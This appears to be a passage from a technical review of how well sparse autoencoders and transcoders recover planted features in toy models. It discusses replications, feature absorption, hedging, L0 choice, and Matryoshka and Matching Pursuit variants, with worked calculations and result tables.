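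Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others had to rebuild the experiment. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* did this for the toy data and published the code. It compared three of the original plots: MMCS with the planted features, the number of dead latents, and agreement with larger dictionaries. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also ran replications. These replications are good evidence that the toy result did not depend on a quirk of one codebase, although some of the data-generating code came from Pierre Peigné, who worked on a related project under Sharkey's supervision. The published replication did not cover the language model results, which were the ones in doubt.

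In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023), Peigné tested whether a better starting point would make training faster. He planted 256 to 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and used raw data samples as the initial dictionary. Each sample is a sum of a few features, so it points partly towards them. The MMCS was about 0.65 before any training, compared with less than 0.3 for the usual starting values. A middling MMCS can therefore mean that the dictionary has merely copied some of its inputs, so the score expected from random directions is too lenient a baseline.

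The head start mostly disappeared later in training. SAEs that began from raw data took longer to reach 0.99 than those that began from the usual starting values. Peigné suspected that rare features slowed them, because few samples contain these features and common features obscure them in the samples that do. Starting from unusual samples sometimes helped, by up to about 10%, but he called these results inconclusive.

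### From toy data to language models

Two groups applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. One, which included Sharkey, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The paper cited the interim report as its motivation and as empirical evidence that an L1 penalty can recover true features. The group trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The interim report had raised the concern that sparse coding might take more compute than training the model itself, but the group's runs on 5 to 50 million activations each took under an hour on one GPU.

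The group had no planted directions to compare against, so it scored how well each latent could be explained. GPT-4 read text on which a latent fired strongly and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. SAE latents scored well above random directions and principal components in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Scores varied widely between latents, and the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

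The signs that had worked on toy data were of little help on real data. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate the best setting. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but noted that confirming this would take many more experiments. An Anthropic researcher had similarly commented on the interim report that the loss had clear elbows on synthetic data but that the team had found none on real data. A smooth curve could also arise if the true features vary continuously in frequency and strength, so that each increase in the penalty suppresses a few more of them.

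The number of dead latents was no more reliable as a guide to the number of features, because it depended heavily on how the SAE was built. In the MLP blocks of the Pythia models, a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could have fewer than half of its latents active enough to interpret. The interim report's reasoning would imply that the block had fewer features than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues instead treated the inactive latents as a failure of their training method, and the problem eased when they gave the encoder and decoder separate weights.

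Bricken and colleagues repaired dead latents during training by periodically resetting each one to point towards inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly, much as a commenter on Peigné's post had suggested. They also trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer, over 500 times as many as the roughly 15 million in the interim report, and found that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. This supports the suspicion that the first language-model SAEs were undertrained, though the evidence is the researchers' own judgment of the latents.

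*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used an SAE even though its team had tried stronger dictionary-learning algorithms. The team chose the weaker method because it scales to very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read from its own activations. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the network can plausibly detect whatever the encoder can. Planted vectors cannot test this concern because no network has to use them. An algorithm that recovers more of the planted features always scores better, however much computation it needs.

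## Dictionaries trained on toy models of superposition

Several groups have trained SAEs on the hidden layers of small networks that learn their own feature directions, an approach a commenter had suggested to Conjecture. They usually start from the ReLU output model of Elhage and colleagues.

### The ReLU output model

The input $x$ has $n$ entries, and each entry is one feature. An entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the input into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

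$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenter has marked as important. Column $i$ of $W$ is what feature $i$ adds to the hidden layer $h$ when it fires at strength 1, so the columns are the true directions for an SAE trained on $h$.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden number, $h$. Without the ReLU, the network can at best keep one feature and drop the other. With the ReLU, training can find $W = [1, -1]$. Feature 1 at strength $a$ then gives $h = a$, feature 2 gives $h = -a$, and the ReLU removes the negative output, so the network recovers either feature without error when it fires alone. If both fire at equal strength, $h$ is zero and the network loses both. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal. It causes no error if the two features never fire together, and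 their networks tended to place mutually exclusive features this way.

Features that usually fire together end up at right angles if there is room, and close together otherwise. If the network has room for only one of two correlated features $a$ and $b$, it stores their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Both columns then have length 0.71 and point the same way. Someone looking only at column lengths would infer two stored features, but the hidden layer contains one direction, so no SAE could separate them. This can't happen by accident with planted vectors, because the experimenter gives each feature its own direction.

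### Composed features in a four-input model

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an L1 SAE merges features that fire together. Demian Till had argued in an earlier post that it would, for the reason behind the "red triangle" latent. The team used two sets of two features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$, analogous to two colours and two shapes. Every sample contained exactly one $x$ and one $y$, and all four combinations were equally likely. The two active features fired at the same strength in one version of the experiment and at independent strengths in the other.

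The toy model had two hidden dimensions and stored all four features in a cross, with $x_1$ opposite $x_2$ and $y_1$ opposite $y_2$. This surprised the team because the features were far from sparse, each firing on half the samples. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ never fire together, so they can share an axis without interfering with each other.

The team then trained SAEs with four latents on the hidden layer, using five learning rates and five penalty coefficients. A correct SAE would have one latent along each arm of the cross. With equal strengths, all five runs at a representative setting favoured the diagonals, such as $x_2$ together with $y_1$, and only one found any true feature. With independent strengths, the SAEs learned almost perfect diagonals at nearly every setting. A few runs with high learning rates and low penalties found true features, but other runs reached a lower loss with diagonals.

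We can calculate how much the L1 penalty favours the diagonals. Suppose that the arms have length 1 and the SAE reconstructs perfectly. If the two features fire at strengths $a$ and $b$, latents on the true features incur a penalty of $a + b$. Diagonal latents rebuild the same activation with strengths $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$, which add up to $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$. Averaging over strengths between 0 and 1 gives:

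| Data | Penalty, true features | Penalty, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs at equal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs at independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs at independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The equal-strength result may not be a failure. Every activation lies exactly on a diagonal, so one diagonal latent explains each activation, while the "true" dictionary needs two latents. A commenter pointed this out, and Anders agreed that the dataset's real features were not the ones he had intended.

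The version with independent strengths is harder to dismiss. Its training data did contain information about the original axes, although another commenter argued that it did not and that the SAE therefore could not be expected to find them. The activations fill a square evenly, and the two coordinates are statistically independent along its sides but not along its diagonals. Independent component analysis uses this difference and would find the sides. The SAE learned the wrong directions because they lower the L1 penalty by about 6%. Counting active latents instead of summing their activations would not have helped, since both dictionaries need two latents per sample.

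Anders and colleagues added Till's proposed penalty on latents that point in similar directions. It made no difference, because the four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four arms. They also tried a variant that used absolute cosines, which either gave the same solution or made some latents collapse onto each other.

Letting some samples contain a single feature was the more useful change. Under the table's assumptions, the true features have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of samples contain a single feature. When the team raised the share to 75%, more of the SAEs found the true features, but many still did not, and no learning rate or penalty was reliably better. At that share the penalty should have favoured the true features, so I would not attribute these failures to the objective.

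Till noticed something similar in the equal-strength runs, where few SAEs came close to the optimal diagonals, and suspected that such tiny networks get stuck in poor solutions.

### Size and correlation

Anders and colleagues noted that two sets of two features are a special case. Two sets of $n$ features contain $2n$ features and $n^2$ pairs with one feature from each set, and both numbers are four when $n = 2$. With ten features in each set, there are 20 features and 100 pairs. Each feature fires on one sample in ten and each pair on one in a hundred, so a latent for a pair is rarely useful, and a dictionary of 20 latents is too small to have one for every pair. The team therefore expected SAEs to find the true features in larger models.

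A commenter replied that larger experiments had already supported this, citing Conjecture's work and its replication, in which SAEs recovered nearly all of 512 features. The frequencies fit the explanation, since with five features active per sample, an average feature fires about once in 100 samples, while two given features coincide by chance about once in 10,000. But the planted features in those experiments were only weakly correlated, so the experiments did not test what happens when two particular features nearly always fire together.

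Anders also objected that the scores were averages over all features. If an SAE replaced two of the 512 features with one diagonal latent, MMCS would fall by only about 0.001. A larger model makes chance combinations rare, but it doesn't stop strongly correlated features from firing together. These include features in a hierarchy, where one feature fires only if another does.

One commenter thought a rotated dictionary was harmless as long as it covered the whole space. Anders doubted this would hold in a language model. If "the" is a true feature and the SAE has separate latents for "the" in different contexts, there may be no simple way to recover the original feature.

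### Recovery scores with 22 stored features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), the unreviewed study that found well-matched but silent latents, also measured recovery in a larger toy model. Bal trained a ReLU output model with 32 inputs and 8 hidden dimensions, in which each input was zero 95% of the time. The network stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important, so only those 22 count as true features. Bal then trained three SAEs with 128 latents each for every setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it.

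| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

Among the TopK SAEs, those with lower error recovered the features less well. On average only about one stored feature is active per sample, so an SAE with 13 active latents can spread each feature over many of them. In 8 dimensions, 128 random directions would pass the 0.9 threshold for about 11% of features, so the SAE with $k = 13$ did no better than chance.

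However, that last figure needs replication. When Bal retrained the SAEs with $k = 4$ and $k = 13$ in a fully deterministic setup, the $k = 4$ SAE again recovered all 22 features, but the $k = 13$ SAE recovered 18. Only three of those 18 had silent latents. Bal attributes the changed counts to training converging to different weights, but the jump from 11% to 82% is much larger than the variation among the original three runs.

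The two silent latents in the $k = 4$ SAE both involve antipodal pairs. Features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions, and the same latent was the best match for both. It fired whenever feature 1 was present alone but never for feature 8, and its cosine with feature 8 was −0.9997. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent per axis and that better training cannot fix this. But an SAE with 128 latents could use two of them for one axis. Even if a second latent had a cosine of +0.999 with feature 8, matching by absolute cosine would still have selected the reversed latent. Only a signed comparison can show whether the SAE missed feature 8 or the feature was matched to the wrong latent.

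Matching directions is also a weaker standard than some theorists use. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines full recovery as latents reproducing the strengths of the true features, in any order, with any extra latents staying at zero. An L1 SAE tends to fail this test because the penalty shrinks its activations. Bal measured the shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and adjusting only their strengths to minimise the error. This raised the L1 SAE's activations by 22.5% on average but barely changed the TopK SAE's.

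These results matter for work that uses SAEs as measuring instruments. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trains L1 SAEs on toy models to measure how much the models store in superposition, on the grounds that the SAEs should recover the underlying features. In Bal's experiment, the share of features that an L1 SAE recovered ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, depending on the penalty.

### Toy models that compute

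The ReLU output model only stores its inputs and reads them back. Layers in a language model also compute new features from old ones, which is harder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a code can preserve a set of yes-or-no inputs without computing whether any two of them are both true.

Establishing when a small trained network computes in superposition has been difficult. Braun and colleagues introduced a test case in which a network with 50 neurons must compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), they split the network's weights, rather than its activations, into components and reported that these matched the known mechanisms. They reported the same match for the ReLU output model, where each mechanism is one column of $W$.

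*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argued that the 50-neuron network mostly exploited a term that mixes the features together, according to the summary in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026). *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then trained a version on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. In that network, each feature has a codeword, a small set of neurons that respond to it. A description using these codewords and three other numbers came within about 10% of the trained network's loss. Knowing the inputs and the target function had not been enough to settle how the 50 neurons worked. The codewords give later tests of SAEs a specific structure to look for in the hidden layer.

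A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE that is better suited to studying computation. It reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output through a few active latents. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, tested transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input exactly, using two neurons:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

This network has all the neurons it needs, so nothing is in superposition. The transcoder found the correct pairs of ReLUs. An L1 penalty produced duplicates, so Olah used a sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active latents.

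He then made 5% of the data repeat a single point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the others at 0. The transcoder learned a latent for that point and rotated its three ordinary latents so that they stayed inactive on it. The point then activated one latent instead of three, and the same incentive to activate fewer latents had produced the diagonals. The transcoder gives the right answer on the repeated point but computes it the wrong way. The original network computes each output from its own input alone, while the new latent makes the first output depend on the second and third inputs as well.

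Olah largely fixed this by also training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives, which show how each output responds to each input. The extra latent disappeared, but some ordinary latents remained slightly rotated. He gives no recovery score and calls the work very preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related problem in a toy model built from logical operations. There, transcoders that span several layers can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same behaviour.

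*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports recovery scores for a network that processes real text. The network is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block allowed to fire at a time. Each block's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors in 256 dimensions. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model's descriptions of them predicted when they fired with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary network of equal performance and 50% for guessing.

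The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with the correct number of latents and the correct $k$. The SAE's normalised error was only 0.038, but its MMCS with the true vectors was 0.465, compared with about 0.25 for random directions. The transcoder had an error of 0.01 and an MMCS of 0.709. It also scored higher than the SAE at other values of $k$ and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants.

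Part of the transcoder's advantage comes from the design of the test. The MLP block has almost the same form as a TopK transcoder, so a transcoder could in principle reproduce it by copying its weights. An SAE receives only the sum of the eight vectors and must infer which of 8,192 neurons produced it. MLP blocks in ordinary language models don't limit the number of active neurons in this way, so the transcoder would have no exact solution there either.

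## Planted hierarchies and correlations

It is often hard to tell why an SAE misses a feature of a trained network. David Chanin and several coauthors built planted datasets that rule out most explanations. The features in these datasets are usually orthogonal, so interference cannot explain a failure. The main remaining difficulty is that some features tend to fire together.

### A child that fires only with its parent

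Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" fires only when a feature for "starts with S" also fires. The "starts with S" feature can also fire on other words. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls the general feature the parent and the specific one the child.

They planted four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, all firing at strength 1, and trained an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, without changing how often the child fired. This produced absorption. The parent's latent still pointed exactly along the parent direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's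 latent pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions.

The L1 penalty explains the absorption. If $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the directions of parent and child, a single latent along $f_p + f_c$ reduces the penalty on samples with both features from 2 to 1.41, as the "red triangle" latent does. The penalty on samples with the parent alone is 1 either way. Averaged over the whole dataset, the penalty for the pair is 0.30 with the correct latents and 0.27 with absorption.

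"Red" and "triangle" also occur separately, so their combination takes an extra latent on top of the two correct ones. Absorption needs no extra latent, because a child feature never occurs without its parent.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that an SAE can move from the correct solution to the absorbed one without its loss ever rising. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent reads the activation along $f_p - \delta f_c$, and the child's latent writes $f_c + \delta f_p$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the penalty on samples with both features is $2 - \delta$, which falls from 2 to 1. This calculation lets the vector the child's latent writes grow longer than 1 as it absorbs. If its length is held at 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, but only to about 1.41.

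The usual scores barely reflect the problem. MMCS in the four-feature example would be 0.93, since only the child lacks an exact match. The parent's latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.8, because it misses the fifth of the parent's firings in which the child is present. With a rarer child, recall would be closer to 1, and someone reading examples of the latent's firings would see nothing wrong.

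It is debatable whether this SAE made a mistake. With fixed strengths, the pair produces only two patterns, the parent alone and the parent with the child. Two mutually exclusive features, one along $f_p$ and one along $f_p + f_c$, would produce the same activations. No method could distinguish the two cases using this data, just as in the four-input model with equal strengths.

A second run gives stronger evidence because the team varied the parent's strength, so the child's latent alone could no longer reconstruct every sample that contained both features. The SAE still absorbed most of the parent. When both features fired at 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27, contributing 1 of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent supplied the remaining 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent's latent did not fire at all. Anyone using this latent to detect the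 parent in such samples would see a weak signal or none.

Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5% of the child's firings came without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on samples with both features. The team also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

### One latent for two features

Absorption happens when the SAE has a latent for each of the parent and child features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) asked what happens when there is only one latent for two features. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other.

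Suppose that both features have strength 1 and point at right angles. Feature 1 fires on 30% of samples, and feature 2 fires on 10%, always with feature 1. The SAE has one latent and no biases, and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the expected squared error is

$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.10\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

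The left-hand term comes from samples with feature 1 alone, and the other from samples with both features. At $\theta = 0$, where the latent matches feature 1 exactly, the error is 0.10. The error is lowest at 22.5 degrees, where it is 0.059 and the latent has a cosine of 0.92 with feature 1 and 0.38 with feature 2. Compared with the latent at $\theta = 0$, this one reconstructs the common samples, those with feature 1 alone, a little worse and the rarer samples with both features much better. Chanin and his coauthors call this hedging.

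A count of recovered features would miss this one too, since 0.92 passes even a threshold of 0.9.

In general, if the features fire on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of samples and together on a share $p_{12}$, the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{12}}{p_1 - p_2}$$

The formula agrees well with a trained SAE. In one experiment, feature 1 fired on 25% of samples and feature 2 on 5%, always with feature 1. The formula gives an angle of 13.3 degrees, so the latent should contain 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, and the trained latent contained about a quarter. The latent mixes in much more of the child feature when the child is present in most of the parent's firings. With the parent alone on 10% of samples and both on 30%, the best angle is 40 degrees, almost halfway between the two features' directions.

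The formula also predicts some blending of independent features, because they sometimes fire together by chance. But the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained had biases, which changed the result:

| Relation | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 does | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 does not | Learned latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
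| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the independent case, the decoder bias learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, equal to the feature's firing rate. The bias is the same on every sample, so it can supply feature 2's average contribution. The latent then only has to supply what changes when feature 1 fires. That change is positive in the second and third rows and negative in the last, which matches what the latents learned.

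A stronger L1 penalty helped only with the positive correlation. In that case, a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty discourages these extra firings. In a hierarchy, feature 2 never occurs alone, and a negative component of feature 2 cannot make the latent fire more often, so the penalty does not discourage these components.

Adding a second latent solved the problem for correlated features but does not solve it for a hierarchy, because an SAE with latents for both parent and child tends to show absorption instead. An SAE with a plain L1 penalty can therefore get the same parent-child pair wrong with either one latent or two. As the dictionary gets wider, hedging becomes less severe and absorption more severe.

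### Too few active latents

A dictionary with the right number of latents can still blend features if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, each firing on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

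A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. With L0 set to 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct dictionary even when training started there, so a bad starting point could not be the cause. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the shared feature but no component of one another's features. Negative correlations produced negative components instead. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

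Negative components would be especially confusing in a language model, where most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

Their explanation is that blending a little of one feature into another's latent lowers the error on some samples by much more than it raises it on others. If two features fire at strength 1 but the SAE may use only one latent, the correct dictionary reconstructs one feature and loses the other, for an error of 1. Tilting the active latent by 0.01 towards the lost feature lowers that error by about 0.02, and adds only 0.0001 on samples where that feature is absent. The decrease is proportional to the tilt and the increase to its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error if the SAE sometimes has to leave out an active feature. They prove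 this for any number of features at right angles, in an SAE without biases that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

The proof does not fully explain the experiments. It predicts positive blending for any two features that ever compete for a place, whether or not they are correlated. The trained SAEs showed no blending of uncorrelated features and negative blending of anticorrelated ones. The pair remark that the tilt reverses sign for anticorrelated features, but their formula depends on the product of two positive strengths, so it cannot produce that reversal. The decoder bias is a more likely explanation. If it supplies each feature's average contribution, as in the one-latent experiments, only the correlation is left to shape the latents.

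They also work through an example with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. Feature 1 fires alone on 40% of samples and with feature 2 on another 40%, while feature 2 never fires alone. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards feature 2, with the second latent fixed on feature 2, lowers the error to 0.154. If the second latent can also move, it can point along the sum of the features, which is absorption and reduces the error to zero.

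A low L0 may also have influenced one of the absorption experiments. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, trained on 12 planted features with $k = 2$. The firing rates they give add up to 2.14 active features per sample on average, slightly more than the SAE could use. Absorption lowers the number needed to 1.9. The experiment shows that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty, but not whether it would occur at a slightly higher $k$, where the correct dictionary also reconstructs perfectly.

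Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the L0 experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 found every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features. Their proofs cover only the case where the SAE's L0 is too low.

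The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. The pair also built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to the same L0, and its error was 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one. Blending probably explains only part of the gap, because the trained SAE had biases and the hand-built one did not.

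Correcting L0 partway through training helped only when the initial value was too high. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many blended latents. Starting too high is therefore safer than starting too low.

### A diagnostic for L0

On a language model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of blending in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, they should point in more similar directions than they otherwise would. With $L$ latents and directions $d_i$ of length 1, the measure is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

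$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{L}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert d_i\cdot d_j\rvert$$

If latents $i$ and $j$ contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. For example, if every latent contains 0.3 of the same feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0.09 instead of zero.

In the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. This remained roughly true when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap. The JumpReLU SAEs also settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties.

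A minimum in $c_{\text{dec}}$ does not guarantee a correct dictionary. When the pair trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. That is the best L0 for an SAE of this width, but the latents still hedged. Like the penalty that Till proposed, $c_{\text{dec}}$ also cannot distinguish the diagonal latents of the four-input model from the correct ones. If the true features point in similar directions, a dictionary with lower cosines could be further from the true features.

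Using the measure requires training SAEs at many values of L0. An automatic search during training worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The curves for language models sometimes had long flat stretches, so the pair recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. They estimate that most published SAEs have such an L0.

### Matryoshka SAEs on a planted tree

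Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE partly to prevent absorption, and tested it on a planted tree of features in 20 dimensions. The root feature was always present. Every other feature could fire only if its parent did, with a fixed probability for each branch. They gave both the Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE as many latents as there were features below the root.

The ordinary SAE showed feature absorption. Its parent latents were inactive when a child feature was active, and its child latents pointed partly in the direction of their parent features. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents stayed active whichever children were present, and each latent aligned with its own feature except for small components of other features.

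This works because the smaller nested dictionaries must reconstruct the activation without the later latents. Suppose the smallest contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If the parent's latent does not fire on a sample with both features, the squared error is 2 instead of 1. With any ordinary penalty weight, this extra error outweighs the gain in sparsity.

But a small nested dictionary is also a narrow SAE, which is the condition for hedging. With the parent on 25% of samples and the child on 5%, a dictionary with one latent does best when that latent tilts 13 degrees towards the child. The full dictionary has a latent for each feature and gains nothing from the tilt, so the final angle should be smaller. This compromise would produce small stray components like those on the planted tree. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption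 for hedging. They suggest balancing the two by changing the weights given to the nested dictionaries, and report that this makes the latents cleaner but leaves some of both problems.

Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct their inputs slightly worse and take somewhat longer to train, depending on the number of nested dictionaries. In the much larger SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite explaining less of the variance.

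### Matching Pursuit on trees with similar siblings

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests a different kind of tree, in which features at different levels are perpendicular but features at the same level may overlap. For example, "animal" would be perpendicular to both "dog" and "cat", but "dog" and "cat" could point in similar directions. The paper calls this conditional orthogonality and cites earlier evidence that language models arrange some hierarchical concepts this way.

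An ordinary encoder computes every latent from the same activation, so it can mistake one sibling feature for another when their directions overlap. If "dog" and "cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an activation made of "animal" plus "cat" gives readings of 1 for "animal", 1 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The encoder has to suppress this false "dog" reading without also suppressing weak readings from inputs where "dog" is present.

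A Matching Pursuit SAE subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next. It might pick "animal" first, which leaves only "cat". It then picks "cat", which leaves nothing, so "dog" never fires.

The team varied the similarity between siblings and scored each SAE on how closely the cosines within a level matched the planted ones and how much similarity appeared between levels, where there should have been none. They report that only the Matching Pursuit SAE preserved both the similarity within levels and the separation between them. The SAEs that failed included ones with a hierarchical objective, the category that includes Matryoshka SAEs. This doesn't contradict the success of Bussmann and colleagues, whose test did not deliberately vary the similarity between siblings. Each team tested its method on the structure it was built to handle.

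Matching Pursuit does not rule out absorption either. It can reconstruct a parent and child perfectly in two steps with either the correct dictionary or the absorbed one, so reconstruction error does not favor the correct one. If it is limited to one step, the error is lower with the absorbed dictionary.

Its main weakness is that it never revises an early choice. Suppose the SAE has perfectly learned three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If features 1 and 2 fire together at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the encoder picks feature 3, which is absent. It then adds 0.16 of feature 1 and still has an error of length 0.12, whereas features 1 and 2 would have reconstructed the activation exactly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that greedy selection may be brittle under extreme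 noise and is poorly suited to non-hierarchical structure.

Each extra step of the sequential encoder lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged, so a user can choose the number of active latents after training. In SynthSAEBench, however, the encoder's flexibility let Matching Pursuit SAEs fit the interference between features, which improved reconstruction without recovering the planted directions.

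## Recovering 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues planted features that fire independently but are hard to recover because 32 of them are packed into each dimension. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs on language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The planted datasets used to study absorption and hedging are difficult for a different reason: their features fire together, though their directions are mostly at right angles.

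### Design and results

The team drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature had a fixed probability of firing on any given sample, and its strength was close to 1 when it fired. In one version of the data, each feature had a 1 in 160 chance of firing on a given sample. In the other, the frequencies had a heavy tail, ranging from about 3 to about 63,000 firings per million samples and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Both versions averaged 20 active features per sample.

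All the SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the true values, so a narrow dictionary or a low L0 can't explain a failure to recover features. The table shows the features recovered at the team's cosine threshold of 0.8.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, heavy-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features | 9% (297 features) |
| JumpReLU | 3 features | 7% (225 features) |
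| Matryoshka | 1 feature | 7–9% |

The abstract of the paper's first version stated that SAEs recover 9% of the features. The revised abstract limits the claim to three of the four architectures, because TopK did much better.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies and 71% with the heavy tail, but a dictionary that had learned nothing could also explain a large part of the variance. At the chance-level cosine of about 0.35, subtracting the contribution of the closest random direction removes about 12% of an activation's variance. If 20 successive choices each removed the same share of what was left, only 7% would remain. An SAE with random latents would leave more than that, because later choices would remove somewhat less and an SAE cannot choose its latents one after another.

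### The rarest features

The heavy-tailed result might come from a lack of data. Korznikov and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 500 million tokens but do not give the number of samples for the synthetic runs. The rarest features would each have fired about 1,600 times in 500 million samples, about 630 times in 200 million (the number Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for SynthSAEBench), and only about 30 times in 10 million.

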